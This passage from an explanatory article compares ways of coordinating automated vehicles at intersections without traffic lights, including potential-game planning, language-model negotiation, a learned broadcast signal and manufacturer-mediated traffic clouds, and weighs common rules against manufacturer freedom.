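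A planner can also treat a vehicle that refuses as if a human were driving it. If 95% of vehicles are equipped and 10% of those refuse, only 85.5% of traffic cooperates, which is below the 90% AIM needs to improve much on traffic lights.

### Building individual goals into the system's plan

A central planner could reduce refusals by proposing plans that no vehicle has a reason to reject. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic*, use a potential game, in which one score for the whole system rises and falls with each vehicle's own score. In simplified form, vehicle i's score uᵢ and the system's score S are

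uᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

S = Σᵢ rᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢⱼ

Here rᵢ covers vehicle i's own progress and comfort, and gᵢⱼ measures how far apart in time vehicles i and j reach the point where their paths cross. S counts each pair once. If vehicle i alone changes its action, only rᵢ and its pair terms gᵢⱼ change. These terms appear in both vehicle i's score and S, so both scores change by the same amount. When S is at its maximum, no vehicle can improve its own score by changing its action alone, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

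The full method adds two sets of weights. The first reflects how strongly each vehicle affects the others, based on the Shapley value, a measure of what a participant contributes to a group. A car already in the intersection therefore counts for more than one that is leaving. The second represents how each driver balances progress against safety. For human drivers, the system estimates this balance by comparing their predicted and actual movements.

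Fang and colleagues simulated an intersection without traffic lights, running 100 trials for each share of automated vehicles, with about eight vehicles per trial. A trial succeeded if nobody collided and every vehicle got through within 40 seconds. The success rate of their method rose from 93% with 37.5% of vehicles automated to 99% with all automated. Without either adaptive weight, it ranged from 79 to 96%. At the lowest share of automated vehicles, collisions occurred in 1% of trials, compared with 5 to 23% under six other methods. No method caused a collision when all vehicles were automated, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the vehicles following the same decision logic.

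They also tested the method at a site called Tongji Small Town with two or three real automated cars and several virtual vehicles. For comparison, two cars ran a start-up's commercial software and met a human driver at the intersection. All three accelerated towards it, braked abruptly after about ten seconds and stopped. The human driver left first, and safety drivers had to move the automated cars at about 24 and 35 seconds. With the potential-game method and three added virtual vehicles, all the vehicles got through. However, the human driver in that run also received the system's suggestions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the planning method.

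The mathematical guarantee weakens when vehicles have different priorities, as vehicles from different manufacturers would. Fang and colleagues state that individual and system scores still change in proportion, but their formula averages the safety weights of each pair. Suppose vehicle i has a safety weight of 1 and vehicle j has a safety weight of 9, so the system uses the average, 5, and all other weights are 1. If vehicle i makes a change that loses 5 points of progress and adds 2 points of safety, its own score falls by 3 (−5 + 1 × 2), but the system's score rises by 5 (−5 + 5 × 2). The best plan for the system can therefore be one that vehicle i has a reason to refuse.

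### Negotiating in language or following a learned signal

Manufacturers may find some preferences hard to express as numbers. *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to negotiate the crossing order. The system first groups vehicles that strongly affect one another. Within a group, each vehicle proposes which should go first in every conflicting pair, and a language model resolves disagreements. A roadside computer then merges the groups' orders into one.

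Deciding the order of vehicles pair by pair can produce a cycle, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The system checks for cycles and renegotiates if it finds one. The number of renegotiation rounds rose sharply above six vehicles, and eight vehicles negotiating without groups reached the limit of 20. Even at 145 milliseconds per round, the time a small onboard model took to decide in the SwarmDrive simulation, 20 rounds would take almost three seconds.

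With groups, all ten simulated cases with two vehicles were safe, as were nine of ten with four and nine of ten with eight. Cui and colleagues assumed instant communication and perfect perception, so neither lost messages nor sensor errors caused the failures. Ten cases per setting are too few to show much beyond feasibility.

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) instead removes negotiation altogether. A central neural network called the Master observes all the vehicles and broadcasts the same four numbers, each between −1 and 1, to all of them. A second network in each vehicle combines these numbers with the vehicle's own position and speed, then raises or lowers the vehicle's target speed by 5 m/s once a second. This second network receives no other information about surrounding traffic.

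The Master was trained on the reward of the worst-performing vehicle, so it could not improve its score by sacrificing one vehicle for the others. Using the average reward instead cut the success rate to 80%. In simulations with three controlled vehicles and two driving at constant speed, the final system had no collisions in 100 runs, while two other learning methods had 31 and 35. The same system succeeded in 94% of runs with five controlled vehicles, although it had trained with at most three.

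The four numbers have no predefined meaning. The Master and the vehicles' networks learned to use them together, partly by adapting to each other in turn, and all the vehicles shared one set of learned parameters. A car with another manufacturer's software could receive the numbers but could not interpret them. The design therefore assumes a common supplier, and Lifshits and colleagues leave mixed fleets to future work.

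A vehicle also cannot easily judge whether it should refuse such a message. It can check whether it can meet a time window, but it cannot tell from four unexplained numbers who goes first or when. An onboard safety check could still stop the resulting motion if it was dangerous. When the researchers replaced the numbers with zeros, the average reward fell from 57 to −305, so a vehicle that ignored the signal would need a different planner to fall back on.

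### Manufacturers' clouds as intermediaries

A traffic centre can send advice to vehicle manufacturers and let each one adapt it, instead of making all vehicles behave alike. Drive Sweden's *Autonomous Driving Aware Traffic Control* (2017) describes a demonstration of this arrangement in Gothenburg by Volvo Cars, the telecommunications company Ericsson, the software company Carmenta, the Swedish road administration and the city.

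The central traffic cloud collected reports of roadworks, lane closures and bad weather, and matched them to stretches of road that Volvo had approved for automated driving. It then sent advice to Volvo's cloud, which decided whether to allow automated driving on each stretch and informed the cars. The central cloud received the decision but could not command a car directly.

The partners gave three reasons for this division. Volvo had accepted responsibility for its cars in automated mode, so it needed the power to block that mode. Only the manufacturer knew what each model could handle. The arrangement also protected privacy, because Volvo's cloud passed on the density of automated cars on each stretch of road, not the position of each car.

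Passing information through each manufacturer's cloud lets one traffic centre work with brands that have different capabilities. The same slippery-road warning might lead one manufacturer to suspend automated driving and another only to lower its cars' speed. But the centre loses detail. In one example from the report, the manufacturer's cloud alerts the centre after three safe stops within three kilometres and three minutes, so a single car stopped in a lane would not trigger the alert.

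Each message also has to pass through another computer. The added delay matters little for closing a road to automated driving but could be too long for a lane change. The project tested only Volvo's cloud, and the partners listed adding a second manufacturer as future work. The demonstration showed that the connection works but did not test how a traffic centre would reconcile conflicting decisions from several brands.

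### A common rule or freedom for manufacturers

Refusals would be easier to predict if all manufacturers used the same decision rule. If every car had to accept a request that needed no more than 2 m/s² of braking and left a fixed safety margin, a roadside computer could calculate most responses in advance. Regulators could test all cars on the same cases, and a manufacturer could not gain an advantage by making its cars yield less than its competitors' cars.

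However, identical rules are not enough. The two automated cars that got stuck at Tongji Small Town ran the same software, and each waited for the other. A common rule has to settle who goes first when vehicles are in equivalent positions. A mistake in a common rule would also affect every brand's cars, rather than only one manufacturer's.

Manufacturers need some freedom because their vehicles differ physically. A loaded van cannot stop as quickly as a sports car, and a car with short-range sensors should refuse some maneuvers that others can accept. Freedom also lets manufacturers introduce better planners without waiting for a new standard. These are much stronger reasons to let manufacturers set different safety limits than to let them decide how readily their vehicles yield to others.

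A rule that treats all brands alike on paper can still favour some of them. Suppose two cars arrive together, and one occupies the conflict zone for 1.5 seconds while the other, which keeps a larger safety margin, occupies it for 2.5 seconds. The more cautious car waits 1.5 seconds if it goes second, whereas the other car would wait 2.5 seconds if the order were reversed. A planner that minimizes total delay will therefore send the less cautious car first, which puts pressure on manufacturers to reduce their safety margins.

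A manufacturer can also gain an advantage by declaring a low braking limit. If the planner asks only cars that can brake at 2 m/s² to yield, declaring a limit of 1.5 m/s² spares the manufacturer's customers every such request. First come, first served avoids both problems but is somewhat less efficient. Alternatively, a planner could keep a running total of the delay it causes each brand and use the totals to break near-ties, although it would need to know the brand of every car.
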